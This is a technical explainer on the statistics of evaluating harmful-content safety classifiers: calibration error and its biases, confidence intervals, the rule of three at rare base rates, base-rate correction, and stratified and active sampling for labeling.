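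Bias correction doesn't solve this. A resampled dataset contains some examples more than once, so the estimator multiplies some residuals by themselves. On average, this adds back the noise the correction was meant to remove.

Sun and colleagues tested the bootstrap on simulated datasets of 100 examples, with 1,000 datasets for each level of miscalibration. When the true error was small, the 90% bootstrap intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time. Their new method reached 90% coverage even at this sample size. Two other general-purpose methods did too, but with wider intervals. The new method also worked for most choices of bins, but its coverage fell short with ten bins and heavily skewed scores, which safety classifiers often have.

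The choice of interval method changed the conclusion for a model that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The model's estimated calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while the interval from Sun and colleagues was 0% to 8.27%, which does not rule out perfect calibration.

They also tested four language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics and asked each model how confident it was in its answers. The ECEs were 37%, 14%, 9% and 7% with 20 bins, and only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 14% on 100 questions if its answers were spread evenly over the 20 bins.

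Researchers still use the bootstrap for this purpose. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses it to estimate intervals for the difference between the calibration error of a model's worst-calibrated group of examples and its overall error, and interprets intervals that exclude zero as evidence of stable differences. The paper uses a smoothed calibration error, which Sun and colleagues did not test. But measured error tends to be higher in smaller groups, so these intervals seem to call for some caution.

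### Simulating a calibrated classifier

A team can find out how high its ECE would be by chance without using any of the formulas above. It simulates labels under the hypothesis of perfect calibration, as Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues define it:

1. Keep the scores of the actual test set.
2. For each item, draw a new label that is harmful with a probability equal to its score.
3. Compute the ECE of these labels, with the same binning method as for the real ones.
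4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
5. Count how many of the simulated ECEs are at least as high as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of simulations, then divide the first by the second to get a p-value.

The average of the simulated ECEs is the null ECE, and their 95th percentile is the cutoff for a test at the 5% level. If the binning method uses the labels, as the monotonic sweep does, it has to run again on every simulated set.

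The measured ECE on the twenty labeled messages was 0.135. The scores are few enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have a 38% chance of getting an ECE of at least 0.135. Rejecting calibration at the 5% level would require an ECE of at least 0.215.

The same simulation works for any other measure of miscalibration. For example, a team could record the largest gap among the bins in each simulated set and use the 95th percentile of those gaps as a limit for the whole diagram, instead of the Bonferroni correction.

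Some tests need neither bins nor simulation. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the examples by score and keep a running total of the residuals, divided by n. For a calibrated classifier, this total fluctuates randomly around zero, and the distribution of its largest distance from zero is known for large samples. At the 5% level, the test rejects calibration when that distance exceeds about 2.24 × √(v/n), where v is the average of p(1 − p) and p is the predicted probability for each example.

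This test is good at detecting errors that go in one direction. If a classifier's scores are 0.05 too high everywhere and v is 0.15, the test would detect the problem about 75% of the time with 500 labels. A test based on ECE with 15 equal-mass bins would detect it only about 40% of the time. The first test is less sensitive to errors that alternate in sign, because they cancel in the running total.

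### Showing that a classifier is well calibrated

All of these tests take perfect calibration as the null hypothesis, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. With 200 labels and 15 bins, a classifier that is off by 0.05 everywhere would pass the ECE test about five times in six. A team could therefore pass by labeling fewer examples. A very large sample, however, leads to rejection even when the error is too small to matter, as happened with the birth-weight models.

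Allowing some tolerance fixes only the second problem. Valentin suggests this for forecasts of continuous quantities, which are checked by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. One of his tests rejects a forecaster only if coverage falls short of its target by more than a tolerance plus a margin for chance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 100 outcomes, the margin is 0.122, so a forecaster can fall short by about 0.17 and still pass. Smaller samples have larger margins, which makes the test easier to pass.

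To show that a classifier is well calibrated, a team has to reverse the test. The team assumes that the error is at least as large as the tolerance and rejects this assumption only if the upper confidence limit is below the tolerance. Sampling uncertainty then makes the test harder to pass, so a classifier tested on a small sample fails. In the forecasting example, the reversed rule would subtract the margin from the tolerance instead of adding it. The margin falls below 0.05 only with about 600 outcomes, so with fewer, even a forecaster whose observed coverage was exactly right would fail.

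The number of labels depends on how far the true error is below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is a root-mean-square gap of 0.05, and the team uses the debiased squared error with 15 equal-mass bins and v = 0.15. If the gap is the same throughout, the standard errors given earlier imply these numbers for an 80% chance of success at the 5% level:

| True gap | Labels needed to show it is below 0.05 |
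|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 |
| 0.03 | 3,200 |
| 0.04 | 10,500 |

*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) uses two thresholds to handle borderline classifiers. Its test must accept classifiers whose calibration error is below the lower threshold and reject those whose error is above the upper one, and it may do either in between. One of its algorithms requires the upper threshold to be more than four times the lower one.

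A calibration band gives a stronger version of the reversed test. If the entire band lies within 0.05 of the diagonal, the team can conclude that no score is off by more than 0.05. By the rough calculation above, if scores are evenly spread, the team would need about 200,000 labels just to make the band that narrow at a score of 0.5.

Another option is to choose a measure that is easier to estimate. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) studies one such measure, the cutoff calibration error. To compute it, sum the residuals in each range of scores, divide by the total number of examples, and take the largest absolute value over all ranges. With n labeled examples, the estimate is provably within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. By this bound, about 200,000 labels guarantee a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, but the bound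 covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

A drawback of the cutoff calibration error for safety classifiers is that it divides by all the examples, not only those in the range. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 messages scored 0.98, but only 40 of those 100 were harmful. The 100 messages contribute only 0.0058 to the cutoff error, so the classifier would easily meet a tolerance of 0.05.

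Guaranteed limits on the ordinary calibration error, the average absolute gap, require the most labeled examples. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) fits a calibration curve to part of the data, measures its distance from the diagonal on the rest, and adds allowances for chance and for error in the fitted curve. Like the earlier estimators, this method needs an assumption about the true curve, such as that it never falls. The alternative is to add a little random noise to every classifier score, which makes the curve smooth whatever its original shape. On three classification tasks, noise with a scale of 1/64 hardly affected how well the classifiers ranked examples.

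Even with the noise, Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million examples to bring the limit within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. If the allowance shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, as their theory predicts, an allowance of 0.10 would take on the order of 100,000 labels. In their simulations, the ordinary ECE was about as accurate as the guaranteed methods for three of four artificial calibration curves, but for the fourth its error stayed large no matter how many examples they used. A team wouldn't know from its labels alone which kind of curve it had.

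## What changes when the harmful class is rare

Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A team that labels 10,000 random messages will find about 10 harmful ones. Even the base rate is then uncertain by roughly a factor of two, with an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The other 9,990 labels are on harmless messages, nearly all with low scores, so they provide little information about whether a score of 0.8 is right.

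### ECE at a base rate of 0.1%

Take traffic in which every message has the same 0.1% chance of being harmful, and three classifiers. The first gives every message a score of 0.1%, apart from meaningless differences in later decimal places. It is perfectly calibrated but can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. The second gives every message a score of 0, and the third gives every message 1%, ten times too much. These are their average results on 10,000 labels with 15 equal-mass bins:

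| Score for every message | True calibration error | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |

The ECE of the first classifier comes entirely from sampling noise. Each bin has 667 messages, of which 0.67 are harmful on average, so about half the bins contain no harmful message and have a gap of 0.1 percentage points. A bin with one harmful message has an observed share of 0.15% and a gap of 0.05 points, and a bin with two has a gap of 0.2 points. The average gap is about 0.1 points, as large as the base rate. A classifier that gives every message a zero probability of harm gets the same ECE as a perfectly calibrated one, and all three classifiers would easily pass an ECE limit of 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

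Equal-width bins make the ECE estimate less noisy, but the estimate then reveals less about calibration. Nearly all scores fall into the lowest bin, so ECE mostly compares the average score with the base rate, as Matsubara and colleagues point out. Errors among the high scores hardly affect it. If 5 of the 10,000 messages score above 0.7 and those scores are 0.50 too high, they add 0.00025 to the ECE, a quarter of the noise in the table.

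*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, which occur in 0.2% to 17.5% of images. Its ECE was 0.018, but at a threshold of 0.5 it never reported 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images. Its Brier score was only 4% better than that of a predictor that ignores the image. A calibrated classifier could also miss these findings, because it may never give a score above 0.5 to a finding that occurs in 2% of images and is hard to see. But a hospital that saw only the ECE wouldn't know that the classifier was useless for those 11 findings at that threshold.

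### Relative error and the range that matters

A gap of one percentage point can be trivial or serious. Matsubara and colleagues compare a prediction of 0.49 where the observed rate is 0.50 with a prediction of 0.0001 where the observed rate is 0.01. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, but the second prediction is too low by a factor of 100.

The observed-to-expected ratio measures error relative to the base rate. The classifier that gave every message a 1% probability of being harmful predicted 100 harmful messages in the sample, and the team found 10. The ratio is therefore 0.10, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.18. Ten harmful messages are enough to detect a tenfold error, though not an error of 50%.

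Dividing ECE by the base rate also gives a relative error, which is 9 for this classifier. But the division also magnifies the noise, so the perfectly calibrated classifier gets a relative error of 1. With 15 bins, reducing the noise to a tenth of the base rate would take about 950,000 randomly sampled labeled examples.

A ratio for all traffic can still hide errors among the high scores. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out predictions below a small cutoff, such as 0.01 or 0.001, because in problems with many classes the tiny predictions can outweigh the rest. With a cutoff at the review threshold of 0.7, an error of 0.50 among the messages above it counts as 0.50, instead of shrinking to 0.00025 when averaged over all messages. But a random sample of 10,000 might contain only five messages above the threshold, so the team would have to deliberately label more of them.

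### The test-based calibration error

Matsubara and colleagues designed their test-based error, the percentage of scores that differ significantly from the observed share in their bin, to have the same scale at any base rate. They checked this by simulation. They trained a logistic model on data where either 50% or 1% of examples were positive, then tested it on about 6,000 examples with the same or a different share of positives:

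| Positives in training | Positives in testing | ECE | Test-based error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

In the last row, positives were twice as common as the model predicted, but the model had the same ECE as the well-calibrated one in the first row. The test-based error differed clearly between the two models. On a real dataset of web pages with few positives, four of five models had an ECE below 0.01, while the test-based error was at least 40% for all five.

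The measure has weaknesses, though. More labels can raise it even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, as in the earlier example. The best network had an ECE of 0.0012 and a test-based error of 16% on 50,000 photographs, 12.5% of which showed dogs. The result also depends on which statistical test is used. Matsubara and colleagues do not settle how many examples a bin needs.

At a base rate of 0.1%, bin size matters a great deal. The test's default settings put 5% to 20% of the data in each bin, or 500 to 2,000 of 10,000 messages. If a bin of 500 contains no harmful messages, the exact 95% interval for its harmful share runs from 0 to 0.7%, so a score seven times the base rate would pass. The five messages scored above 0.7 would share a bin with at least 495 others. Even if that bin contained all 10 harmful messages in the sample, its observed harmful share would be at most 2%, and the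 test would reject a score of 0.8 whether or not it was right. Those five messages are only 0.05% of the sample, so they would barely change the result either way.

### The rule of three

Most traffic gets low scores, and a team may want to show that very little of it is harmful. Often the labeled sample from this range contains no harmful messages at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none among n random labels is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

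(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a team labels n randomly sampled messages and finds none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful messages is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 labels with no harmful message among them. If the team finds one harmful message, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, about 6.3/n, so the same claim would take about 4,700 or 6,300 labels.

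These numbers are minimums, because a range that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 labels have only a 22% chance of including no harmful message. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

A limit of 0.1% may also be too weak to be useful. If the base rate is 0.1% and almost all traffic falls in the low-score range, a classifier could miss nearly every harmful message and the harmful rate in that range would still be just under 0.1%. To show that the classifier misses no more than a tenth of harmful messages, the team needs a limit of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 labeled messages, none of them harmful.

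*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to tests of whether AI models produce harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. A perfect result only shows that the rate is below 0.57%.

The rule assumes independent examples, but test prompts often come from a small number of templates. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough approximation and recommends a model that includes the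 correlation directly.

A clean sample also puts an upper limit on the rate only for the population it was drawn from. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean sample of benchmark prompts, however large, can't establish the rate for traffic that differs this much from them.

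### From a balanced benchmark to real traffic

Even if a benchmark's messages resemble real ones, its base rate usually doesn't. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message with a certain score is harmful:

odds of harm = (frequency of that score among harmful messages / its frequency among harmless ones) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

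The first factor is a likelihood ratio. On the benchmark, the second factor is 1, so a score of 0.9 means a likelihood ratio of 9, as it did for LLaDA-Guard. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds fall to 9/999, a probability of 0.9%. In general, with a benchmark base rate of π_b and a traffic base rate of π_t:

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × [π_t/(1 − π_t)] / [π_b/(1 − π_b)]

| Score on a half-harmful benchmark | Probability of harm at a 1% base rate | At 0.1% |
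|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages on the benchmark are each like those in traffic, and that only their proportions differ. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and says it often arises because researchers over-represent a rare class in their training data. Astronomers have long used the correction to look for quasars, which are very rare in sky surveys. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) describes training on roughly equal numbers of each type of object and then adjusting the probabilities. Speaker verification systems often avoid the problem by outputting the likelihood ratio, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, so that each user can apply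 their own base rate.

Safety benchmarks can easily violate the assumption. Their harmless messages are often deliberately tricky, such as medical questions about overdoses, while most harmless traffic is mundane. If benchmark harmless messages are five times as likely to score 0.9 as ordinary ones, the true probability that a message with that score is harmful is 4.3% instead of 0.9%. Real attacks may also be worded differently from benchmark attacks, which changes the likelihood ratio in ways no formula can predict. In that case the team has to recalibrate on labeled traffic.

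The correction also requires knowing the base rate in traffic. With 10 harmful messages in 10,000 labels, the corrected value for a score of 0.9 could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

A test set with almost no harmless messages can't be used to make a correction, because it doesn't show how often harmless messages get high scores. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tuned the thresholds of a Polish safety classifier on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic prompts, 97% of which are about crime. The classifier then flagged every safe input as crime. This was hardly visible on the benchmark itself, where a classifier that labels every prompt as crime and nothing else would get an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91. Tuning on data that included safe text fixed the problem, but the classifier then caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

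### Training on rebalanced data

Developers often rebalance the training data so that a classifier trains on enough harmful examples, either by dropping some of the harmless ones (undersampling) or by adding harmful ones. Both methods teach the classifier the wrong base rate. If a developer keeps one in ten harmless examples at random, the odds implied by every score become ten times too high, and dividing those odds by ten corrects the scores. Giving harmful examples more weight in training can have the same effect, because it also changes the base rate the classifier learns.

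Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage on five datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. One method was SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. These are the averages:

| Training method | ECE | AUC (ranking, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Extra weight on positives | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
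| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

The recalibration in the last row is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores on held-out data with the original base rate. The odds correction doesn't work for SMOTE, because interpolation changes the distribution of the positives as well as their number.

Undersampling did the most harm on the most imbalanced dataset, which had 70 negatives for every positive. It raised ECE there from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left, because a control model trained on a subsample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But the control's subsample was also balanced, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the wrong base rate, which could account for the whole increase. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would score every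 example 0.5, and with 1.4% positives its ECE would be 0.486. The original ECE of 0.008 is also less good than it looks, since it is more than half the base rate.

The benefits of rebalancing are also in doubt. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that new variants of SMOTE usually beat the original in their inventors' tests. But in independent studies, the gains shrank when researchers used strong models and tuned the decision threshold, and resampling damaged calibration. Intharah and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with class weights and a tuned threshold, and reporting calibration. Their evidence comes from tabular data, so it may not carry over fully to language models.

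They also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set then has the wrong base rate too, so a classifier can look well calibrated there and still greatly overestimate the probability of harm in real traffic. With SMOTE, the test set may also contain artificial examples derived from training examples, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

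*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) shows that when a model with many inputs separates its training data perfectly, it distorts the training scores of the rare class more than those of the common class. A team that recalibrates on the training data would therefore expect new harmful messages to score higher than they do, which is another reason to use held-out data.

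### How often a flag can be right

Bayes' rule also limits the precision of a classifier, which is the share of its flags that are right. The relevant likelihood ratio is now the share of harmful messages that it flags (its recall) divided by the share of harmless messages that it flags (its false positive rate). Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows that a precision of at least α at a base rate of π requires

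likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 1%, a classifier has to flag harmful messages at 99 times the rate of harmless ones for half its flags to be right. At 0.1%, the ratio is 999. The table gives the highest false positive rate that a classifier with 80% recall can have:

| Base rate | For half of flags to be right | For 90% of flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 8.9% |
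| 5% | 4.2% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 0.1% | 0.080% | 0.0089% |

Pollanen studies the software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial. Violent re-arrest rates are typically 2% to 5%, and the published evidence suggests likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, only 11% of the people flagged as high risk would later be arrested for violence.

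Safety classifiers can do much better than that, but harm may also be much rarer. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested Polish guard models on real user prompts. Their own small model had a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 78%. HerBERT-PL-Guard, which is the same size, had a false positive rate of 4.70% and a precision of 32%. On 3,000 prompts, these figures work out to 66 correct flags out of 85 for their model and 65 out of 206 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, so nearly all of the difference in precision came from false alarms.

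Wróbel and colleagues labeled only the prompts that a guard had flagged, so recall is unknown. Because recall can't exceed 100%, the two models' likelihood ratios (recall divided by false positive rate) are at most about 159 and 21. If the false positive rates stayed the same in traffic where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, at most about 14% of the first model's flags and 2% of the second's would be correct.

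Showing that a false positive rate is low enough also takes many labels. By the rule of three, establishing a rate below 0.0089% requires about 34,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

Recalibration doesn't improve precision, as Pollanen proves for any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order. If the team moves its threshold along with the scores, it flags the same messages as before. A higher threshold usually raises precision, but the classifier then misses more harmful messages.

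If the team keeps its threshold at 0.7 after correcting the scores for a 0.1% base rate, it may receive almost nothing to review. A message reaches a corrected score of 0.7 only if its likelihood ratio is at least 2,331, and few messages may have one that high. To catch more harmful messages, the team would have to lower its threshold and accept that most messages it reviews will be harmless.

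## Choosing which examples to label

When harmful messages are rare, nearly all the messages in a random sample are harmless. Because the classifier has already scored every message, the team can instead label more of the high-scoring ones and correct for the uneven selection afterwards.

Suppose a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones. The team sorts the messages by score into three groups:

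| Group | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Low | 990,000 | 140 | 0.014% |

The team doesn't know how many messages are harmful, and it can label 3,000 of them. A random sample of 3,000 would include about three harmful messages, so its estimate of the number of harmful messages would have a relative standard error of √(0.999/3), or 58%. Only about three of the sampled messages would fall in the top group.

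### Sampling weights

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. If the team labels 107 of the 1,000 top messages, each has a 10.7% chance of selection. Its sampling weight is the inverse of that chance, 9.3, which is the number of messages it stands for. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the harmful total adds up the weights of the harmful messages in the sample:

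estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i

where y_i is the label (1 if harmful) and π_i is the message's chance of selection. Suppose the team labels 107 top messages, 377 middle ones and 2,516 low ones, with weights of 9.3, 23.9 and 393. If it finds 54, 15 and 0 harmful messages, the estimate is 505 + 358 + 0, or 863.

The estimator is right on average because a harmful message with selection chance π contributes 1/π with probability π, so it counts once on average. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it remains right on average as long as every message has some chance of selection.

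### Optimal allocation

The variance of the estimated total is

Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h

where N_h is the number of messages in group h, n_h is the number labeled, and S_h is the standard deviation of the labels, √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for a harmful share of p_h. (The formula ignores a small gain from labeling a large part of a group.) The variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Large groups get more labels, and so do groups whose labels vary more.

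| Group | S | N × S | Labels | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.500 | 500 | 107 | 4% |
| Middle | 0.196 | 1,764 | 377 | 13% |
| Low | 0.012 | 11,772 | 2,516 | 84% |

The relative standard error is now 26%. Random sampling would need about 15,000 labels to match that. The low group receives 84% of the labels but still accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty, because its 140 harmful messages are hard to find.

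Proportional allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size, would assign the three groups 3, 27 and 2,970 labels. The standard error would be 50%, only slightly lower than with random sampling.

The team has to guess the S values before it has any labels. Moderate errors don't matter much, but with fewer than about 420 labels in the low group, the estimate would be less precise than one from random sampling. If the team thought the low group held 10 harmful messages instead of 140, it would label 277, 978 and 1,745 messages, and the standard error would be 29%. With no labels in the low group, the estimate would settle near 860 however many labels the team bought.

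A team can also give some messages a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates the share of each day's views that went to policy-violating content. The system selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has a chance. A language model then labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. In three areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

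They also simulated 10,000 labels from a population with 0.5% violations. Using the score to choose examples narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because violations with low scores then had very large weights.

If scores are calibrated, even selecting in proportion to the score is too aggressive. In the million-message example, it would send about 420 labels to the low group and do no better than random sampling. When harm is rare, the best chance of selecting an item is roughly proportional to the square root of its score, and using it brings the standard error back to 26%. Selecting in proportion to the score itself worked in the Pinterest simulation because those scores weren't calibrated. Harmless items averaged 0.2 and violations 0.8, so the scores varied far less than the true probabilities.

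### When one message counts as 393

Under the optimal allocation, the 2,516 labels in the low group include only 0.36 harmful messages on average. There is a 70% chance that they include none, which gives an estimated total of around 860. There is a 25% chance that they include exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 1,250. With two or more, the estimate is at least 1,650. The estimates therefore fall into separate clusters that depend on one or two labels, rather than the bell curve that readers might assume from a standard error of 26%.

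The usual error bars are also too narrow when the low group's sample has no harmful messages. That group's estimated variance is then zero, and the calculated standard error for the total is only about 12%. But by the rule of three, the low group could contain up to 1,180 harmful messages, more than the estimate for all traffic. It is safer to report the low group separately, with an exact upper limit.

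At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues check for days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate, and experts review those items before the team accepts a sudden rise as real. Their dashboards also show the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an item's weight in the estimate. It falls when the weights are very unequal. For the optimal allocation above, it is about 2,570, even though the estimate is as precise as one from 15,000 random labels. The effective sample size accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more harmful messages, so a team should also track how many harmful messages it finds.

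### The best allocation depends on the claim

The optimal allocation for the harmful total is not the best one for checking high scores. With 107 labels in the top group, the 95% margin on its harmful share is about 9 percentage points. Moving 293 labels there from the low group narrows it to 5 points and hardly affects the total:

| Allocation | Top | Middle | Low | Standard error of total | Margin for top group |
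|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | 3 | 27 | 2,970 | 58% | too few labels |
| Optimal for the total | 107 | 377 | 2,516 | 26% | ±9 points |
| More labels at the top | 400 | 377 | 2,223 | 27% | ±5 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 38% | ±3 points |

The margins apply to future traffic of the same kind. The third allocation is clearly better than the second for a team that acts on high scores. If the team only needs to check those scores, it can skip labeling the other groups.

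### What happens without the weights

The optimal sample contains about 69 harmful messages out of 3,000, or 2.3%. Someone who treated it as a random sample would overestimate the base rate by a factor of 23.

Leaving out the weights also makes calibration measures wrong. Suppose the top group has a mean score of 0.70, which is 0.20 too high, and the other two groups have the right mean scores. With the groups as bins, the calibration error for all traffic is 0.20 × 0.001, or 0.0002. The unweighted sample gives 0.20 × 107/3,000, or 0.0071, which is about 36 times as large. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.83 for all traffic but 0.76 in the unweighted sample.

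A reliability diagram can still be right without weights if selection depends only on the score, because messages with the same score then have the same chance of selection and the observed share of positives among them is not distorted. The diagram can be wrong when a bin mixes messages with different selection chances, or when selection depends on something besides the score. For example, rebalancing by label, as developers do with training data, changes the share of positives at every score.

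User reports are a common example. Suppose users have reported half the messages scored 0.5, and 80% of the reported messages are harmful, compared with 20% of the others. The true harmful share is 50%, so the score is right. If the team labels reported messages at four times the rate of the others, the unweighted harmful share among labeled messages is (4 × 0.8 + 0.2)/5, or 68%, and the classifier seems to underestimate harm. Weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of being selected brings the share back to 50%.

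### How much stratified evaluation saves in practice

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested these designs on an image classifier across more than 30 tasks. They predicted how likely the classifier was to be right on each image, sorted the images into ten strata by that prediction, and estimated accuracy from a small labeled sample. The reduction in mean squared error from the best designs ranged from none to about tenfold, depending on the task.

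Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than random sampling, because the S values came from the classifier's own overconfident predictions. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult to classify, its mean squared error was 38% higher. With calibrated predictions from a stronger model, the error was 50% lower. But the researchers calibrated those predictions on half of each dataset, using labels that a team with a small budget wouldn't have.

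Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default because it is essentially never worse than random sampling. It is sensible when errors are common, but it would give the top group only three labels in the million-message example. When harm is rare, a team needs unequal allocation, with a minimum number of labels for the low group in case the scores there are wrong.

The allocation can also be adjusted as labels arrive. The method in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) gives every group a minimum number of labels, then keeps sampling from the group whose estimated variance, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is highest relative to the number of labels it already has. It can also learn the groups themselves. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) similarly adapts the selection probabilities for problems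 with as few as one positive in a million. Neither method provides much information about a group in which it has found no positives.

### Active testing

Active testing applies the same idea to a model's average loss, such as its error rate or log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer). A second model, the surrogate, predicts which items will have high loss, and the tester mostly labels those. *Active Testing* (2021) explains that choosing the items a model is least certain about would normally overstate its loss, because those items tend to be harder than average. The standard estimator, LURE, corrects for this by weighting each item.

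*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the log loss of language models on text classification tasks, including hate speech. The surrogate model, which guided the choice of examples to label, was a language model with a few labeled examples in its prompt, and it could be much smaller than the model under test. With up to 400 labels, active testing reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The paper's approximate 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value only 88% of the time.

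The weights can also cancel the benefit. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of LURE did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks where models write out their answers. When the surrogate was confident about a question that the tested model got wrong, the question had a small chance of selection and a very large weight. The harmful messages in the low group cause the same problem.

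They replaced the individual weights with five strata, based on how much a small model's answers disagreed when it answered each question ten times. Across 3,000 simulated runs per setting, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones.

This is far less than the fivefold saving in the million-message example, partly because wrong answers are much more common than harmful messages. The method also adds a constant of 0.75 to every estimated S to guard against bad guesses. Since S can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome, the allocation stays fairly close to proportional. With the same constant, the top group in the example would get about five of the 3,000 labels.

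### Prediction-powered estimates

A model can also label all the messages, and the team can then use human labels to correct its mistakes. This is prediction-powered inference. If g is the model's label or score, the estimate of the harmful share is

λ × (average g on the unlabeled messages) + average of (y − λg) on the labeled messages

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased. With λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. Leaving out the second term is risky. Intervals that treated the model's predictions as the truth missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

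If g is the classifier's own score and λ is 1, the second term is the average of label minus score, which is the gap that a mean calibration check measures. If each score in the million-message example equals the harmful share of its group, the standard error of the harmful total with 3,000 random labels falls from 58% to 50%, the same as with proportional allocation. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the two approaches perform about equally well when predictions are calibrated.

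A language model used as a judge may be more accurate than the classifier, but false alarms quickly reduce that advantage when harm is rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the million messages, it makes about 999 false alarms and only 900 correct flags. With λ = 1, the standard error is 61%, slightly higher than without the judge. With λ = 0.47, the best value, it is 44%. These figures assume the human labels are correct.

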